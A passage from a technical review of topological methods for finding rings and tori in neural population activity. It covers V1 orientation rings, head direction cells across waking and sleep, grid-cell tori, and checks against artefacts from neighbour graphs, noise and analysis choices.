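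Rotating the picture by half a turn should give direction cells an open curve, and the geodesic test found no loop there, which makes this a good negative control. The researchers also selected groups by how strongly each neuron preferred an orientation or a direction. Most datasets of untuned neurons had no loop, as expected, but many datasets of neurons that responded to angles 90° apart also had none. Choosing the 100 clearest examples of those neurons produced a loop in 14 datasets, so the loops may have been missing because there were too few strongly tuned neurons.

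Beshkov and colleagues argue that straight-line distance fails because the data are curved. The first two principal components explained only 36 percent of the variance on average, whereas they would explain all of it for a noiseless flat circle. Bell-shaped tuning with a width of 20° would give about 43 percent, so curvature can account for most of the difference. But with such tuning the first ten components would explain 99 percent of the variance, and in the data they explained only 79 percent. Noise or less regular tuning probably accounts for much of the rest.

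Isomap, t-SNE and UMAP usually showed the ring too, but on several datasets they produced more than one circle. This was rare, particularly with Isomap. Since the rotating images should give one circle, the extra circles are direct evidence that dimensionality reduction can add loops to neural data.

The ring appears in the rotation experiment because only one property of the picture changed, so it does not describe V1 activity in general and is not evidence of a ring attractor. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* (Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues, 2026) found high-dimensional activity in mouse V1 responses to 2,800 natural images. Its method estimates the number of dimensions locally, so curvature should inflate the result much less than with PCA. Beshkov and colleagues consider an attractor an unlikely explanation for the ring because visual responses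 depend so strongly on the stimulus.

### Too few angles to find the neighbours

Beshkov and colleagues estimate that finding the loop reliably takes about 1,000 neurons and more than 60 angles. On the folded ring, the number of angles determines how large k can be before opposite points become neighbours:

| Number of angles | Largest k without a link between opposite points |
|---|---|
| 8 | none |
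| 36 | 4 |
| 60 | 8 |
| 126 | 20 |

With eight angles, each point is closer to the opposite point than to either neighbour on the ring, so no choice of k gives the right graph. Adding neurons does not change this if their responses have the same pattern.

An earlier study of several lower and higher visual areas in mice had this limit. It used electrode recordings from the Allen Institute in which the mice saw gratings drifting in only eight directions. The study also compared straight-line and geodesic distance on simulated rings built from sine waves. When the rings were strongly curved, persistent homology failed with straight-line distance but succeeded with geodesic distance.

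The recordings gave a less clear result. Beshkov and colleagues report often finding circles, especially when all the gratings drifted at the same temporal frequency, but also many shapes more complicated than a circle. Temporal frequency is a second property of the stimulus, so varying it can turn a ring into a surface. The complicated shapes could reflect real differences between areas, but eight directions are too few to rule out errors in the graph.

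The earlier study built its graph by linking all pairs of points closer than a maximum distance chosen in advance. A cutoff large enough to connect the sparse parts of the data may create shortcuts in the dense parts. A kNN graph has shorter links where the data are dense, but it gives an outlying point k links however far away its neighbours are.

### Why geodesic distance did so little in the benchmark

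In the 50-dimensional benchmark, geodesic distance performed only slightly better than straight-line distance. Damrich and colleagues found similarly small gains with distances based on the neighbour graphs of UMAP and t-SNE, so building a distance from nearest neighbours is not enough to overcome this noise.

One difference between the benchmark and V1 is curvature. The benchmark's circle lies in a flat plane, so even perfect geodesic distances would increase the distance between opposite points only from 2.00 to 3.14. On the folded ring, that distance rises from 2.00 to 12.70, so geodesic distances could help far more.

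Noise also makes wrong links more harmful. On the noiseless 12-point circle, a wrong link across the middle hardly affects the loop, which ends at 2.00 instead of 2.07. The link is nearly four times as long as a correct one, so it is a poor shortcut for most pairs. It brings its own two ends much closer and six other pairs closer by about 0.07 each, but the other 59 pairs do not change.

High-dimensional noise removes this protection by lengthening every link. At σ = 0.25 in 50 dimensions, links between neighbours grow from 0.52 to about 2.55, but the link across the circle grows only from 2.00 to about 3.20. Going half way round takes six neighbour links, or 15.3 in total, so the wrong link is now a large shortcut. Using average distances, the bars are:

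| Noise | Correct links only | With one link across the circle |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.52 to 2.07 | 0.52 to 2.00 |
| σ = 0.25, each point an average of 25 measurements | 0.72 to 2.88 | 0.72 to 2.16, and 2.06 to 2.16 |
| σ = 0.25, single measurements | 2.55 to 10.21 | 2.55 to 7.66, and 3.20 to 7.66 |

In the bottom row, one wrong link produces two loops of nearly equal persistence, and the detection score falls from 1 to 0.13. Averaging 25 measurements restores one dominant loop. The V1 analysis averaged over repeated responses, while the benchmark used single noisy points, which is probably an important reason their results differ. Noise also makes wrong links more likely, an effect not included in the table.

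Adding points would not necessarily fix the benchmark result. More points shorten the links around a noiseless circle, which makes a wrong link easier to detect. But noise keeps neighbouring points far apart however densely they cover the circle, and each extra point adds chances for a wrong link. In an experiment with a fixed number of presentations, using more angle bins also leaves fewer responses to average in each bin. An analyst therefore has to balance the spacing between angles against the noise in each bin, and 126 bins worked well enough for these recordings.

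Geodesic distance is thus most useful for a strongly curved ring with dense coverage and little noise. If a contrastive embedding shows a ring but geodesic distances between single noisy moments show no loop, noise may have created shortcuts. Averaging can help if the experiment repeats the same conditions, but in an unlabelled recording it is not obvious which moments to average.

### Checking the neighbour graph

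The first check is to raise k step by step from the smallest value that connects the graph, recording the two longest bars each time. A loop that appears at only one value of k may depend on a few accidental links. Losing the loop at a large k is less informative, because shortcuts eventually destroy any ring. On the folded ring with 126 angles, for example, the loop should persist up to k = 20 and break up at k = 21. A sudden change like this is a reason to inspect the new links. With the adaptive method, the analyst varies the starting value and notes how many distances needed a larger k.

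A second check is to delete links one at a time and recompute the barcode. A graph of 126 points with k = 4 has at most 504 links, so the analyst can test them all. In the folded ring with one wrong link, deleting that link lengthens the path between its ends from 2.00 to 12.70, whereas deleting a correct link at most triples the distance between its ends. If deleting one link makes the loop disappear, the ring depends on a single pair of points, as a false ring does at its seam. A real ring with a sparsely covered stretch can also depend on one link, so the analyst should look at more data from that stretch before rejecting the ring.

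Deleting links one at a time does not reveal shortcuts that come in groups. When every point in the folded ring links to its opposite, removing one of these links lengthens the path between its ends only from 2.00 to 3.43, because the path can take the neighboring shortcut instead. The analyst would have to remove the whole group or lower k.

Spectral distances such as effective resistance average over many paths, so comparing them with geodesic distances on the same graph can help detect isolated wrong links. If effective resistance gives one loop and geodesic distance gives two, an isolated wrong link is a likely cause. But agreement between them does not rule out a group of wrong links that create shortcuts, since both distances use the same links.

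When the experimenter knows the stimulus angle, a plot can reveal such a group. Beshkov and colleagues arranged the points around a circle in order of angle and drew a line between every two that were closer than a threshold in the original space. Lines between nearby angles follow the rim, and lines across the middle join responses to very different angles. The angles determine only where the points appear in the plot, so unlike the labels in a contrastive embedding, they can't create any of the lines. For orientation cells, however, lines across the middle correctly join angles 180° apart, so the analyst has to compare such lines with the neurons' tuning before removing them.

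## The head direction ring: a loop confirmed without a contrastive embedding

The ring in V1 formed because the experimenters rotated the pictures. Head direction cells allow a test that V1 does not, because they stay active during sleep, when the animal cannot see which way it is facing. Two groups found a ring in these cells without using a contrastive encoder or the mouse's heading as an input. One of them also found it in sleeping mice.

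### Why heading should give a ring

If the preferred directions of the recorded cells cover the whole circle, a full turn of the head should move their activity once around a closed curve, regardless of the animal's position or speed.

Two cells can be enough to produce a loop. Suppose they prefer 0° and 90°, and each fires in proportion to the squared cosine of the angle between the heading and its preferred direction, with no firing beyond 90°. As the head turns full circle, their joint activity traces a triangle with corners at (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), which gives one loop in a barcode. But both cells are silent for every heading from 180° to 270°, so that quarter of the circle maps to the single point (0,0). A barcode can therefore show a ring even when the recorded activity is identical for many headings.

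### A barcode from one-second spike counts

In 2019, a group led by Ila Fiete at MIT analysed existing recordings from the anterodorsal thalamic nucleus, a brain region where many cells respond to head direction. The recordings came from seven mice that foraged freely in an open arena and slept between sessions. The group included every recorded thalamic cell, whether or not it was tuned to direction. Most of the detailed results come from three mice, with 37, 10 and 22 cells.

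On a straight track, the round trip is itself a loop, so a ring in the neural activity may just reflect the task. The behaviour of the mice in the arena varied along at least five dimensions, two for position and one each for heading, speed and rate of turning, so a ring in their neural activity would be much simpler than their behaviour.

The steps of the analysis stayed at different distances from the original space:

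| Step | Measure of activity | Space |
|---|---|---|
| Barcode | square root of spike counts in 1 s bins | ten Isomap dimensions, or all cells if there were fewer than ten |
| Fitting a curve and reading off an angle | square root of firing rates, smoothed over about 100 ms | usually three Isomap dimensions |
| Checking the fit | the same | one dimension per cell |

Taking the square root makes the variance roughly the same for all but the quietest cells. Without it, the busiest cells would add the most noise to the distances.

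For the mouse with 22 cells, reducing the data to ten Isomap dimensions discards much less than the reduction to three dimensions that Nakai and colleagues used in the T-maze. A false link in the neighbour graph could still affect the barcode.

In that mouse, one loop appeared at a scale of about 16 and lasted until about 43, so its death scale was 2.7 times its birth scale, far above the 1.25 the benchmark required. The barcode showed no sign of a torus or anything more complex. Edvard Moser, a neuroscientist who was not involved, told MIT's McGovern Institute that earlier data had given only indirect evidence of such a ring.

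The statistical evidence for the ring is less complete than the visual evidence. The plots omit bars that are short relative to the others in the same barcode, rather than comparing them with a null distribution from shuffled data. For noisy recordings, the group also removed the 20 percent of points with the fewest neighbours. This clears stray points from the middle of a ring, but it could also open a hole in a filled disc whose centre is sparsely covered. Measuring how often that happens would require putting shuffled data through the same filter.

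A later analysis of the same session fitted two models to the spike counts instead of computing a barcode. One model had a hidden variable on a circle, and the other had a hidden variable on a line. The circular model predicted held-out data better, with an average log-likelihood ratio of 127 and a standard error of 30 over ten splits. This makes it less likely that the ring depends on Isomap or on the choice of which bars to display.

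### Fitting a curve to the ring

A barcode shows that a loop exists but not where each moment lies on it. To find those positions, the MIT group fitted a closed curve made of straight segments, usually 12, through the point cloud. The fit minimised the product of the curve's length and the distance from the points to the curve. Including the length discourages needless detours. The group then measured distance along the curve from an arbitrary starting point, rescaled it so that the full loop was 360°, and gave each moment the angle of the nearest point on the curve.

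This procedure returns an angle for any data, even points on a straight line, so the evidence for a ring has to come from the barcode beforehand. The fit does not require only three dimensions. Fitting the curve in the space of all cells gave slightly better angles in two of the three mice, although the procedure sometimes failed in that space.

After the group chose the starting point and direction of travel to match the measured heading, the fitted angle followed that heading closely. Equal distances along the curve also corresponded to equal turns of the head. This even spacing is more informative than it would be in a contrastive embedding, where the loss itself spreads the points out.

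### From a detected loop to an angle

Circular coordinates provide the angle without fitting a curve. De Silva, Morozov and Vejdemo-Johansson, in *Persistent Cohomology and Circular Coordinates*, describe how to compute them from a loop in the barcode. The 12 points on a circle, linked to their neighbours at scale 0.52, show the steps:

1. Choose a long bar and a scale at which its loop exists, and keep the edges and triangles present at that scale.
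2. Take the whole number that persistent cohomology assigns to each edge, which is the number of turns the angle makes along it. These numbers cancel around every filled triangle but not around the hole. For the 12 points, the edge from point 12 to point 1 can have the value 1 and all others 0.
3. Spread the turn over the edges. At this stage all points have the same angle, and the whole turn happens on one edge. Give each point $a$ a number $f(a)$ and replace the value $\alpha(ab)$ of each edge by

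$$\bar\alpha(ab)=\alpha(ab)+f(b)-f(a)$$

4. Choose $f$ to make the sum of the squares of $\bar\alpha$ as small as possible. The total around the hole stays at one turn, because the added differences cancel along any closed path. Each of the 12 edges ends up with 1/12 of a turn.
5. Multiply the fractional part of $f(a)$ by 360° to get the angle of point $a$. The 12 points get 0°, 30°, 60° and so on.

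The software works modulo a prime number and converts the results back to ordinary whole numbers near zero. De Silva and colleagues advise against the prime 2, because 1 and −1 are equal modulo 2 and the direction of travel is lost. A common choice is 47, where 46 stands for −1.

The least-squares step can distort the angles if the points are unevenly spaced. With one of the 12 points missing, the gap covers 60° of the circle. At scale 1.00, where the loop appears, the method assigns the gap 107°, because many overlapping edges cover the rest of the circle, and shrinking them all reduces the sum of squares more than stretching the one edge across the gap increases it. At scale 1.66, near the end of the bar, more edges cross the gap, and the method assigns it 83°.

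In *Decoding of neural data using cohomological feature extraction*, Rybakken, Baas and Dunn (2017) chose a scale 90 percent of the way along the bar. They also spread the angles more evenly by giving more weight to edges that many short cycles around the hole have to pass through.

Computing the angle at a late scale is risky if the ring folds back on itself. On the folded ring from the V1 example, with coefficients modulo 47, the bar runs from 0.72 to 3.87, and the scale 90 percent of the way along it is 3.56. Opposite points are linked from 2.00 onward, so the angle computed at 3.56 would go round twice for each turn of the ring and give opposite directions the same value. Cells with a single preferred direction are unlikely to cause this, but some cells in the recordings had two, possibly because the spikes of two neurons had been mixed up.

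### The second analysis of the same mice

Rybakken and colleagues used recordings from the same experiment, so the two studies' samples of mice are not independent, but most of their steps differ. Rybakken and colleagues also included cells from the postsubiculum, a cortical area with head direction cells, and reduced the activity to six principal components instead of using Isomap.

They first smoothed each spike train with a Gaussian of standard deviation one second, so that only slow changes remained. Sampling every 25.6 ms gave at least 70,000 moments per recording. They thinned these to 100 points and moved the points towards denser parts of the cloud, while a repelling term kept them apart. They computed the barcode from these 100 points, which are much further from the raw data than the method's name suggests. They then gave each remaining moment the angle of the nearest of the 100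 points.

With only 100 points, the decoded angle can take at most 100 values. *Sparse Circular Coordinates via Principal Z-Bundles* (Perea, 2018) gives formulas that also start from a small subset but define an angle everywhere near the data, which would avoid the jumps between values.

In a second round, Rybakken and colleagues kept only the neurons whose firing carried enough information about the decoded angle, and reduced the smoothing to 250 ms. This made the angle more precise, but it can't confirm the loop a second time, because choosing neurons that follow a loop tends to make that loop clearer. The first-round barcodes are the real test, and they were mixed. Some had one prominent loop, but in others the researchers found it hard to separate the loop from noise.

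### What the match with heading establishes

In the hippocampal embedding trained on labels, the angle of the ring matched the rat's position, but position was one of those labels. Here, the researchers did not use heading to smooth the spikes, find the loop or assign the angles. They used it only afterwards, to choose where the decoded circle starts and which way it runs. Those two choices cannot make an unrelated angle follow the head for half an hour, so the match shows that the loop represents heading and was not caused by, say, a brain rhythm.

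The barcode is the evidence that the activity forms a closed loop. The match between the angles and their labels shows what position on the loop represents, but it does not show closure, since the angles on the wrapped line of 100 points would match their labels just as well.

The three mice in the MIT group's detailed results were also the ones with a decoding error below 0.5 radians, or about 29°. The group attributes the larger errors in the other four mice to too few cells, which is plausible, but the close match comes from the recordings in which decoding worked.

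Both groups report that the decoded angle explained the firing better than the measured heading did. In the mouse with 22 cells, 25 percent of the shared variation between neurons remained unexplained after accounting for the measured heading, compared with 6 percent after accounting for the decoded angle. In cell-by-cell comparisons, the decoded angle did significantly better in two of the three mice. In the third, which had ten cells, the difference was not significant (P = 0.11).

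Some of this advantage comes from the method, because each neuron's own spikes help set the decoded angle, which is then used to predict those same spikes. The MIT group held out 20 percent of the time points, but no neurons. Predicting each neuron from an angle decoded from all the others would be a fairer comparison.

Some evidence also suggests that the difference is real. In one recording, Rybakken and colleagues found 90 episodes, lasting two seconds on average, in which the decoded angle explained the firing better than the measured heading did. The decoded angle tended to be clockwise of the heading in some parts of the box and anticlockwise in others, which random noise would not produce. The mouse's internal sense of direction may have shifted near certain features of the box. The cells may also follow something close to head direction, such as gaze, or the camera may have tracked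 the head imperfectly.

When Rybakken and colleagues subtracted the firing predicted by the decoded angle, they found no second loop in the remaining activity, but one dimension of it was related to running speed. The MIT group found little structure beyond the ring in the thalamic cells alone, and suspects that the speed signal came from the other region.

### How many cells a ring needs

The mouse sessions that decoded well had between 9 and 50 recorded cells. *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System* tests how such cell counts affect the result, using simulated cells and the recorded path of a rat. The path lasted 1,000 seconds and gave 5,000 moments, which the analysis reduced to 1,000 by repeatedly adding the moment farthest from those already chosen. It also deleted moments when all cells were silent, which keeps them from filling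 the hole.

For head direction cells, with tuning curves 90° wide at half their height, the barcode had one long loop and no cavity, as it should. But the simulations do not give a success rate for rings. They vary cell number, tuning width and noise only for grid cells, whose activity forms a torus:

| What varied | Effect on finding the torus |
|---|---|
| Number of cells, no noise | reliable from about 20 cells |
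| Realistic spiking noise | about 80 cells needed |
| Narrower firing fields | more cells needed |
| Irregular tuning from cell to cell | beyond a certain level, more cells do not help |
| Added cells with unrelated activity | reliable if they number less than twice the grid cells |

The grid cell counts can be roughly converted to head direction cell counts if what matters is how many cells respond at each location. Each simulated grid cell covers about 18 percent of the repeating unit of its pattern, so 20 cells give an average overlap of 3.7. A head direction cell with a 90° width covers 25 percent of the circle, so about 15 such cells give the same overlap. By the same conversion, 80 noisy grid cells would correspond to about 60 head direction cells, more than any of these mice had.

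The mouse recordings probably needed fewer cells because the MIT group counted spikes over one second, whereas the simulations used 0.2 seconds. Longer bins average out noise but blur fast head turns. The conversion also assumes that preferred directions are random. A few cells whose preferred directions happen to be evenly spaced would do better, and many cells that share a preferred direction would do worse.

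Mixing head direction cells with another tuned population can change the topology that the barcode shows. With grid cells added, for example, it may show a higher-dimensional torus or only the shape of the larger population.

### The ring during REM sleep

In an awake mouse, the activity of head direction cells could trace a ring simply because the cells respond to signals from the eyes and balance organs, just as V1 activity traced one in response to the rotating picture.

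In REM sleep, the outside world no longer supplies these signals. If they alone coordinated the cells, the activity should shrink to a point or scatter away from the ring. The MIT group computed a new barcode from REM activity and again found a single long loop. When it placed REM and waking activity in the same Isomap layout, the two rings almost coincided. A decoder trained on waking data could not have shown this, because it assigns a direction to any activity.

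The sleeping brain therefore produces the ring itself. There is no true heading to compare with the REM angle, so interpreting that angle depends on the overlap between the REM and waking rings.

The ring persisted in REM sleep, but the angle moved around it differently. When a mouse is awake, the angle tends to keep turning the same way for a short time. In REM sleep it wandered at random. Its mean squared change grew steadily, by 0.52 to 1.3 square radians per second across the three mice, which corresponds to a typical drift of 40° to 65° in one second.

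### From a persistent ring to an attractor

The MIT group concludes that the head direction system has continuous attractor dynamics. In their review, Khona and Fiete write more generally that researchers have concretely identified such dynamics in brain systems. Fiete also led the sleep study, so the review is not an independent assessment.

To see what happens when activity leaves the ring, the group also measured its average movement in different parts of the space. On the ring, movements in different directions mostly cancelled. Away from it, the net movement was larger and mainly back towards the ring, as expected if the ring is an attractor.

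Measurement noise alone could produce the same pattern. Even if the true state never leaves the ring, a noisy measurement may place it outside at one moment. The next measurement has different noise, so the point will on average appear to move back. With rates smoothed over 100 ms and steps of 100 ms, this effect would return the point about 22 percent of the way in each step. The group's control shuffled the movements among the points. This removes both the noise effect and any real attraction, so the control cannot distinguish them.

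This is a serious concern because the group also found that independent spiking noise could account for the thickness of the waking ring. The published plots of the return movement come from the mouse with ten cells, where single spikes matter most. One could use half of the cells to identify moments off the ring and the other half to measure whether the activity returns, so that noise independent between cells could not make it appear to return.

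*Residual dynamics resolves recurrent contributions to neural computation* (Galgali, Sahani and Mante, 2023) describes how hard it is to infer a circuit's own dynamics from recordings of only some of its neurons. Galgali et al. study how repeated trials vary around their average path. Sleep has no repeated trials, so an analyst would have to measure the variability around the ring instead.

The activity's staying near the ring is stronger evidence, because uncorrected disturbances would build up over minutes of sleep and spread the ring into a cloud.

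A ring attractor also has to treat all directions alike. Across ten sessions, the decoded angle was at each direction for a similar amount of time, with differences no larger than the variation between sessions. This is a weak check, because noise can hide favoured directions. With a diffusion of 1.1 square radians per second, a drift of up to 30° per second towards four favoured directions would make those four only about 1.6 times as common as the directions between them.

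The group also found that the size of each change in angle did not depend on the angle. The average signed change would be a more sensitive test for drift. A drift that reached 3° in 100 ms would be small compared with the random steps of about 19°, but averaging the 14,679 steps within 30 ranges of direction would reduce the uncertainty to about 1°, enough to detect it. A drift of a few degrees per second could still go unnoticed.

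Even if the ring is an attractor, the recordings do not show which brain region holds it. The random movement in REM sleep was 20 to 50 times larger than a model predicted from independent noise in each neuron. The group could reproduce it by adding a noisy input that pushes the activity along the ring, which fits a network that adds up turn signals. But thalamic activity would also follow such an input if the thalamus were copying a ring held in another region. The group accepts that it cannot tell whether the dynamics arise within the anterior thalamus or depend on connections with other areas.

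## Grid cells: loops that three-dimensional embeddings hide

A three-dimensional plot can easily show a single ring, like the one that head direction cells trace. Grid cells are harder to plot because their activity can contain two or three independent loops. A plot with too few dimensions may hide some of them, and an analyst who sees only a shapeless cloud could wrongly conclude that the activity has no loops.

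### Why a grid module should form a torus

A grid cell fires at many places in a room, and these places form a hexagonal pattern. Grid cells come in groups called modules. *Hexagons all the way down* describes an idealised module in which every cell's pattern has the same spacing and orientation but is shifted by a different amount. When a rat moves by exactly one spacing along an axis of the pattern, every cell in the module returns to the firing rate it had before.

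All the module's distinct states therefore fit into one rhombus-shaped tile of the floor. When the rat leaves the tile on one side, the activity continues as if the rat had entered on the opposite side. Joining opposite sides of the tile gives a torus, so the Betti numbers should be (1,2,1), even though the open room has no loops.

The paper models each cell's firing as a sum of three plane waves, which also shows how many dimensions the torus needs. If $x$ is the rat's position, $s_i$ the shift of cell $i$, and $k_j$ the direction and frequency of wave $j$, the firing rate is, up to a constant,

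$$r_i(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{3}\cos\big(k_j\cdot(x-s_i)\big)=\sum_{j=1}^{3}\big[\cos(k_j\cdot s_i)\cos(k_j\cdot x)+\sin(k_j\cdot s_i)\sin(k_j\cdot x)\big]$$

Firing depends on position only through six numbers, a cosine and a sine for each of the three waves. The torus therefore lies in six dimensions, however many cells the module has. Real firing patterns are less regular and need more dimensions.

### Four long bars in a reduced space

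In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* (2022), Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues looked for this torus in recordings of six modules from three rats with implanted probes. They recorded the rats foraging in a square box, running on an elevated track shaped like a wagon wheel, and sleeping. The main analysis excluded cells that also responded to head direction, which left 65 to 165 cells per module and session.

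For each module and condition, the researchers processed the spikes as follows:

1. Smooth each spike train over about 50 ms (25 ms for slow-wave sleep) and sample the rates every 50 ms. When the rat is awake, discard moments when it moves slower than 2.5 cm/s.
2. Keep the 15,000 moments with the highest average firing rate, which add up to 12.5 minutes.
3. Put all cells on the same scale and keep the first six principal components.
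4. Thin the points to 1,200, favouring points with many close neighbours.
5. Compute new distances from the first step of UMAP, and then the barcode.

UMAP normally builds a graph of neighbours and then arranges the points in two or three dimensions to match it. Gardner and colleagues used only the graph. Each point $i$ has a link to each of its 800 nearest neighbours $j$, with strength $m'_{ij}$. The strengths in the two directions combine to give a distance $D_{ij}$:

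$$m'_{ij}=e^{-d_{ij}/\sigma_i},\qquad m_{ij}=m'_{ij}+m'_{ji}-m'_{ij}m'_{ji},\qquad D_{ij}=-\ln m_{ij}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two points as seen from the origin. The scale $\sigma_i$ is chosen so that the strengths at each point add up to $\log_2 800$, or about 9.6, so it is larger where neighbours are farther away. Strengths of 0.5 and 0.2, for example, combine to 0.6, which gives a distance of 0.51. These distances make the barcode less sensitive to uneven coverage, and computing them doesn't require a three-dimensional layout.

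The test therefore ran on a reduced space instead of raw spike counts, so it was less direct than the V1 test, which kept one coordinate per neuron. Gardner and colleagues say they needed the reduction to demonstrate the torus firmly, so their evidence concerns the six strongest patterns of shared activity during the busiest moments.

In the box, all six modules had four long bars, one for the single connected piece, two for the loops and one for the cavity. Each was longer than any bar of the same kind in 1,000 shuffles that shifted each cell's activity in time by its own random amount. The four bars also appeared on the track, even though the track distorted individual cells' hexagonal patterns.

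The bars indicated a torus in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. Module S1 showed no torus in either kind of sleep, possibly because it had only 72 cells. Module R1 showed none in slow-wave sleep until the researchers restricted the analysis to the 69 of its 111 cells that tended to fire in bursts. They identified these cells by the timing of their spikes in the box, but analyzed them separately only after the full module had shown no torus.

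### Another shape with the same four bars

A sphere with two circles attached, like a head with two ears, has the same Betti numbers as a torus. Ivshina, Anikeeva and Zhou (2025), in *Doughnut or Mickey Mouse?*, applied a stricter test to the same recordings. It uses the cup product, which combines the two loops algebraically. The result is nonzero for a torus, where the loops cross and together determine the surface around the cavity, but zero for the sphere with ears, where the loops are unrelated to the cavity.

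Counting the results by condition shows where the evidence is strongest:

| Condition | Datasets | Four long bars | Cup product also indicates a torus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open box | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Track | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| REM sleep | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Slow-wave sleep | 6 | 4 | 3 |

The stricter test confirms the torus in 12 of the 15 waking datasets but only 5 of the 12 sleeping ones. The lower count in sleep matters because sleep provides the best evidence that the torus does not depend on what the rat perceives. Gardner and colleagues argue that connections within the network maintain the torus.

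The failures do not show that the activity has a different shape. In two waking datasets, the cavity appeared only after the longest loop had ended, so the two could not combine at any scale. For the other eight, Ivshina and colleagues suggest that the cause may be too few cells, a mixture of cell types or their own thinning of the data to 500 points. On a simulated torus with strong noise, the test succeeded in 80 percent of runs with 250 points but in none with 150, so thinning can make the test fail.

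The circular coordinates provide separate evidence for a torus. On the sphere with ears, moving around one circle would hardly change the angle assigned to the other, so the pairs of angles would lie mostly along a cross. In the rats, the two angles varied along two axes of the floor, 60° apart, and most cells fired around a single combination of angles, as expected from the rhombus-shaped tile.

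### Three loops in 75 cells

Hermansen, Klindt and Dunn (2024), in *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior*, made three-dimensional embeddings of the activity of all 483 grid cells from one of these rats, including those tuned to head direction. They used UMAP and two versions of CEBRA, one with cosine distance and the other with Euclidean. None of the plots had a recognisable shape.

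Mixing modules can remove the torus from the activity itself, so the embeddings may not be why it is missing. One module cannot distinguish two places that are one spacing apart, but a module with a different spacing can. Together, the modules may give every place in the box its own state, in which case the activity has the shape of the floor instead of a torus. The researchers make a similar point, that the activity of all neurons together may reflect only the task.

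They separated the cells by comparing the firing of every pair at time lags of up to three seconds and grouping cells with similar correlations. This step used neither position nor head direction, although Gardner and colleagues had used position to identify the 483 cells as grid cells. The largest group had 75 cells, and its activity was also unreadable in all three embeddings.

Hermansen and colleagues then reduced the activity of the 75 cells to eight principal components and divided each by its standard deviation. This step, called whitening, stops one strong pattern from dominating the distances. Noise or sparse sampling can easily hide a small ring, because its loop fills in at a small scale. Whitening would enlarge such a ring, but would also enlarge a component that contained only noise.

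The choice of eight dimensions fits the plane-wave model, since six can hold the grid pattern and two more can hold a ring for head direction. This is only a rough guide, because cells that respond to particular combinations of position and direction produce patterns in further dimensions.

Next, the researchers thinned the points in two steps. The first removed every point within a set distance of one already kept. This evened out the coverage but tended to keep outliers, so the second step favoured dense neighbourhoods, as in Gardner's analysis. The resulting barcode had three long bars representing loops. One circular coordinate followed the rat's head direction, and the other two followed the axes of the hexagonal pattern.

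Three independent angles describe a three-dimensional torus, which has the Betti numbers (1,3,3) according to *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System*. Hermansen and colleagues did not look for the cavities in this group because the computation takes a lot of computing power and needs more cells. The three bars alone could therefore come from three rings joined at one point. The match with behaviour makes this unlikely, because a foraging rat can face any direction at any place, whereas on joined rings only one angle can change at a time.

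The same approach found a ring in head direction cells during slow-wave sleep, where earlier pipelines had failed to find one. The cells came from the set of mouse recordings in which the MIT group found rings during waking and REM sleep. For the slow-wave data, the approach smoothed the activity over about half a second, grouped the cells by their correlations and kept three whitened components. A failure to find a loop in sleep may therefore depend on the processing as much as on the activity.

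### Why three dimensions are too few

The same problem occurs in fewer dimensions when a ring is mapped onto a line, because at least two angles must land on the same point. Flattening the ring onto the diameter through 0° and 180° puts 30° and 330° together, so the barcode no longer contains a loop, even though all the ring's points are still included.

The same rule applies in higher dimensions. A closed shape without edges cannot fit into flat space of its own dimension without overlapping itself. A three-dimensional torus needs at least four dimensions, so any continuous three-dimensional plot of it must put different states in the same place. CEBRA's usual output leaves even less room, because normalisation puts all points on a sphere, whose surface has one dimension fewer than the number of outputs:

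| Shape | Fewest outputs without normalisation | Fewest outputs with normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 2 |
| Torus | 3 | 4 |
| Three-dimensional torus | 4 | 5 |

A normalised CEBRA plot with three outputs therefore cannot faithfully show even the ordinary torus of a single module. Methods without normalisation can, and Gardner and colleagues used UMAP to obtain a doughnut-like plot from 149 cells. A plot with overlaps might still show one of three loops clearly while folding the other two, so a visible ring may be only part of a larger structure.

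This limit comes from the number of outputs, not from contrastive learning. CEBRA could have more outputs, as in the hippocampal analysis, and the analyst could compute a barcode from the embedding instead of looking at a plot. Hermansen and colleagues also used only one model for each distance, and their thinning left uneven time gaps, which would disrupt any pairing by time. Their comparison shows that a three-dimensional CEBRA plot can miss loops, but it doesn't test how well a larger, carefully tuned CEBRA model would do.

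### Could the choices have created the torus?

An analyst who can choose the cells, components and moments might eventually find a combination that gives a torus by chance. Hermansen and colleagues used different settings for different recordings:

| Recording | Smoothing | Components | Points in the barcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat grid cells, open box | 60 ms | 8 | 2,200 |
| Mouse grid cells, wheel and open box | 270 ms | 6 | 1,200 |
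| Mouse grid cells, virtual track | 100 ms | 7 | 1,200 |
| Mouse head direction cells, slow-wave sleep | 500 ms | 3 | 700 |

Some differences are reasonable, since the recordings differ in method and in the expected number of loops. Gardner and colleagues applied nearly the same procedure to all 27 datasets, but their reasons for keeping six components were that the barcode was clearest with six and that the rat's position explained the first six much better than the later ones. The waking analysis was therefore not entirely independent of position.

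di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, measured how much such choices matter. They compared each barcode with an idealised torus barcode and gave the loops and the cavity separate scores from 0 to 1. Including cells tuned to head direction lowered the loop score of module R1 on one day to 0.25, although its other grid cells had scored fairly high. Two datasets that had passed the shuffle test, one from R3 and one from S1, appeared to have more than two long loops.

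The scores also fell drastically when di Sarra and colleagues replaced the most active moments with random ones. The strict cup-product test doesn't test the effect of this choice, because Ivshina and colleagues reused the original preprocessing. *Topological decoding of grid cell activity via path lifting to covering spaces* (2025) reused it too, and also starts from the 15,000 most active moments. However, when Gardner and colleagues used the torus from these moments to assign positions to the rest of the session, most cells still fired around one place each on it.

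The shuffled controls address part of the objection. Both groups processed the shuffled activity in the same way as the real data, so selecting active moments and reducing dimensions cannot explain the long bars if the cells fire independently. But the shuffles do not account for a search over settings. Hermansen and colleagues used 100 shuffles and set the threshold at the 99th percentile. At that threshold, ten independent attempts would give at least one false loop about 10 percent of the time. To correct for this, the analyst would have to repeat the whole search on each shuffled dataset.

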